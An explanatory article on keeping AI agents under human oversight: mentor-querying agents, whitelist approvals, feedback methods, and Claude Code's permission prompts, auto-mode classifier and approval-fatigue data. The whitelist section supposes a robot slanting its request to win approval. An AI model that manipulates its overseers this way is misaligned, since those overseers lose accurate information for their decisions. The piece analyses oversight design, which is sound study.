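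The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent's models of the world must include the true one, and its models of the mentor must include the mentor's actual policy. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the true rewards must never fall below some positive minimum. The set of models must include every model that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits, and a program must be able to recognise E within related limits. To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, the designer must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

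The robot treats harmless new events the same way as harmful ones. If nobody has ever opened a door in the building, a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves the first opening to the mentor. After that, "a door opens" has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it. The theorem may still cover "a door opens while the cat is in the hall", but a more complicated event usually has a smaller c and so needs a higher β. The mentor's behaviour, including any accidents, thus works as a whitelist, and β determines how finely the robot distinguishes between events on it.

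In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. The paper gives no time limit for either result. According to the paper, useful bounds on lost reward are impossible in worlds this general because some mistakes are permanent. The agent also doesn't just copy the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time at any β.

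This agent can run only with very simple sets of models, because tracking the probabilities otherwise takes far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its caution, but they don't test one.

### Asking to extend the list

A mentor takes over only one action at a time, whereas an addition to a whitelist can be permanent. Turner wanted an agent that proposes new entries to be indifferent to the answer, and the delivery robot shows why. It earns 2 without permission to open the door and 6 with it. If a slanted description of the door raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 90%, it adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the robot's expected earnings on every delivery.

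It is awkward to use the reward to make the robot indifferent to the user's answer. If the designer adds 4 whenever the user refuses, the robot earns 6 by asking, whatever the answer, so it has a reason to ask for things it doesn't need. If the designer instead subtracts 4 after a yes, the robot earns 2 whatever the answer, and the minute it spends asking leaves it worse off, so it never asks. The decision to ask therefore needs a rule separate from the robot's reward, such as the minimax-regret queries of Zhang and colleagues or the mentor test in Cohen and Hutter's design. Fixing the wording of the question would also make it harder for the robot to slant it.

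Approvals can be mistaken even when the agent asks honestly. Turner thought that the agent should notice when an approved outcome might not be what people wanted, and check again. That requires some understanding of what they want, which the whitelist was supposed to make unnecessary. His whitelists also allow any change that a chain of allowed changes would produce, so one approval can permit more than the agent asked about. If opened parcels may already become flat cardboard, a user who lets the robot open parcels also lets it flatten them. One-time permission avoids this, but the agent then has to ask again each time.

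The person who answers also has to do a lot of work. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several ways to collect judgments:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random query | Gives the exact penalty for an action picked at random | People can't easily put a number on it |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action picked at random | A single action reveals little about the whole plan |
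| Correction | Watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong | It needs constant attention |
| Demonstration | Does the task a few times | It gives no information about places the person never goes |

In the experiments, corrections needed few samples, while random queries and strict approvals greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Some tests used 7,000 queries, which would take a person nearly ten hours to answer at five seconds each. The feedback was simulated, so it did not reflect human fatigue.

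Sometimes it is easier to change the agent's surroundings, for example by moving the rug. In the same paper, a person chooses the alteration whose reduction in side effects, minus its cost, is largest. The agent then replans, and the person undoes the alteration if side effects don't fall or if the agent can no longer complete its task within an agreed slack. This can remove side effects that no policy could avoid in the original room. The method suits a household or a warehouse much better than a public road.

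### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files for a programmer. Its original default was to ask for permission before doing either, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic found that people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue.

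One alternative is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so that they can't do anything dangerous. The agent can't act outside the sandbox, but it doesn't have to ask permission inside it. Anthropic considers this approach safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. An incomplete whitelist requires the same kind of setup work.

In auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user gets a prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, so most decisions are made without the user. Anthropic says the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment, and that it may block harmless actions. The company recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment, which limits what the agent can affect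 if the classifier makes a mistake.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The software blog Hyrax reports better evidence from a test with dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

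If these results carry over to ordinary work, requiring permission for every action gives far less protection than it appears to. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, so it isn't a ban either. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but customers who chose it may differ from the rest. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and users of Anthropic's programming interface, so they could still choose who approves an action.

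People seem to respond differently when asked to approve a whole plan. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. If so, designers should ask users fewer and larger questions, which also fits the earlier case for limiting risk over a plan instead of per action. But a programmer may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or makes the code ugly, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people recognise a dangerous plan more reliably than a dangerous command.
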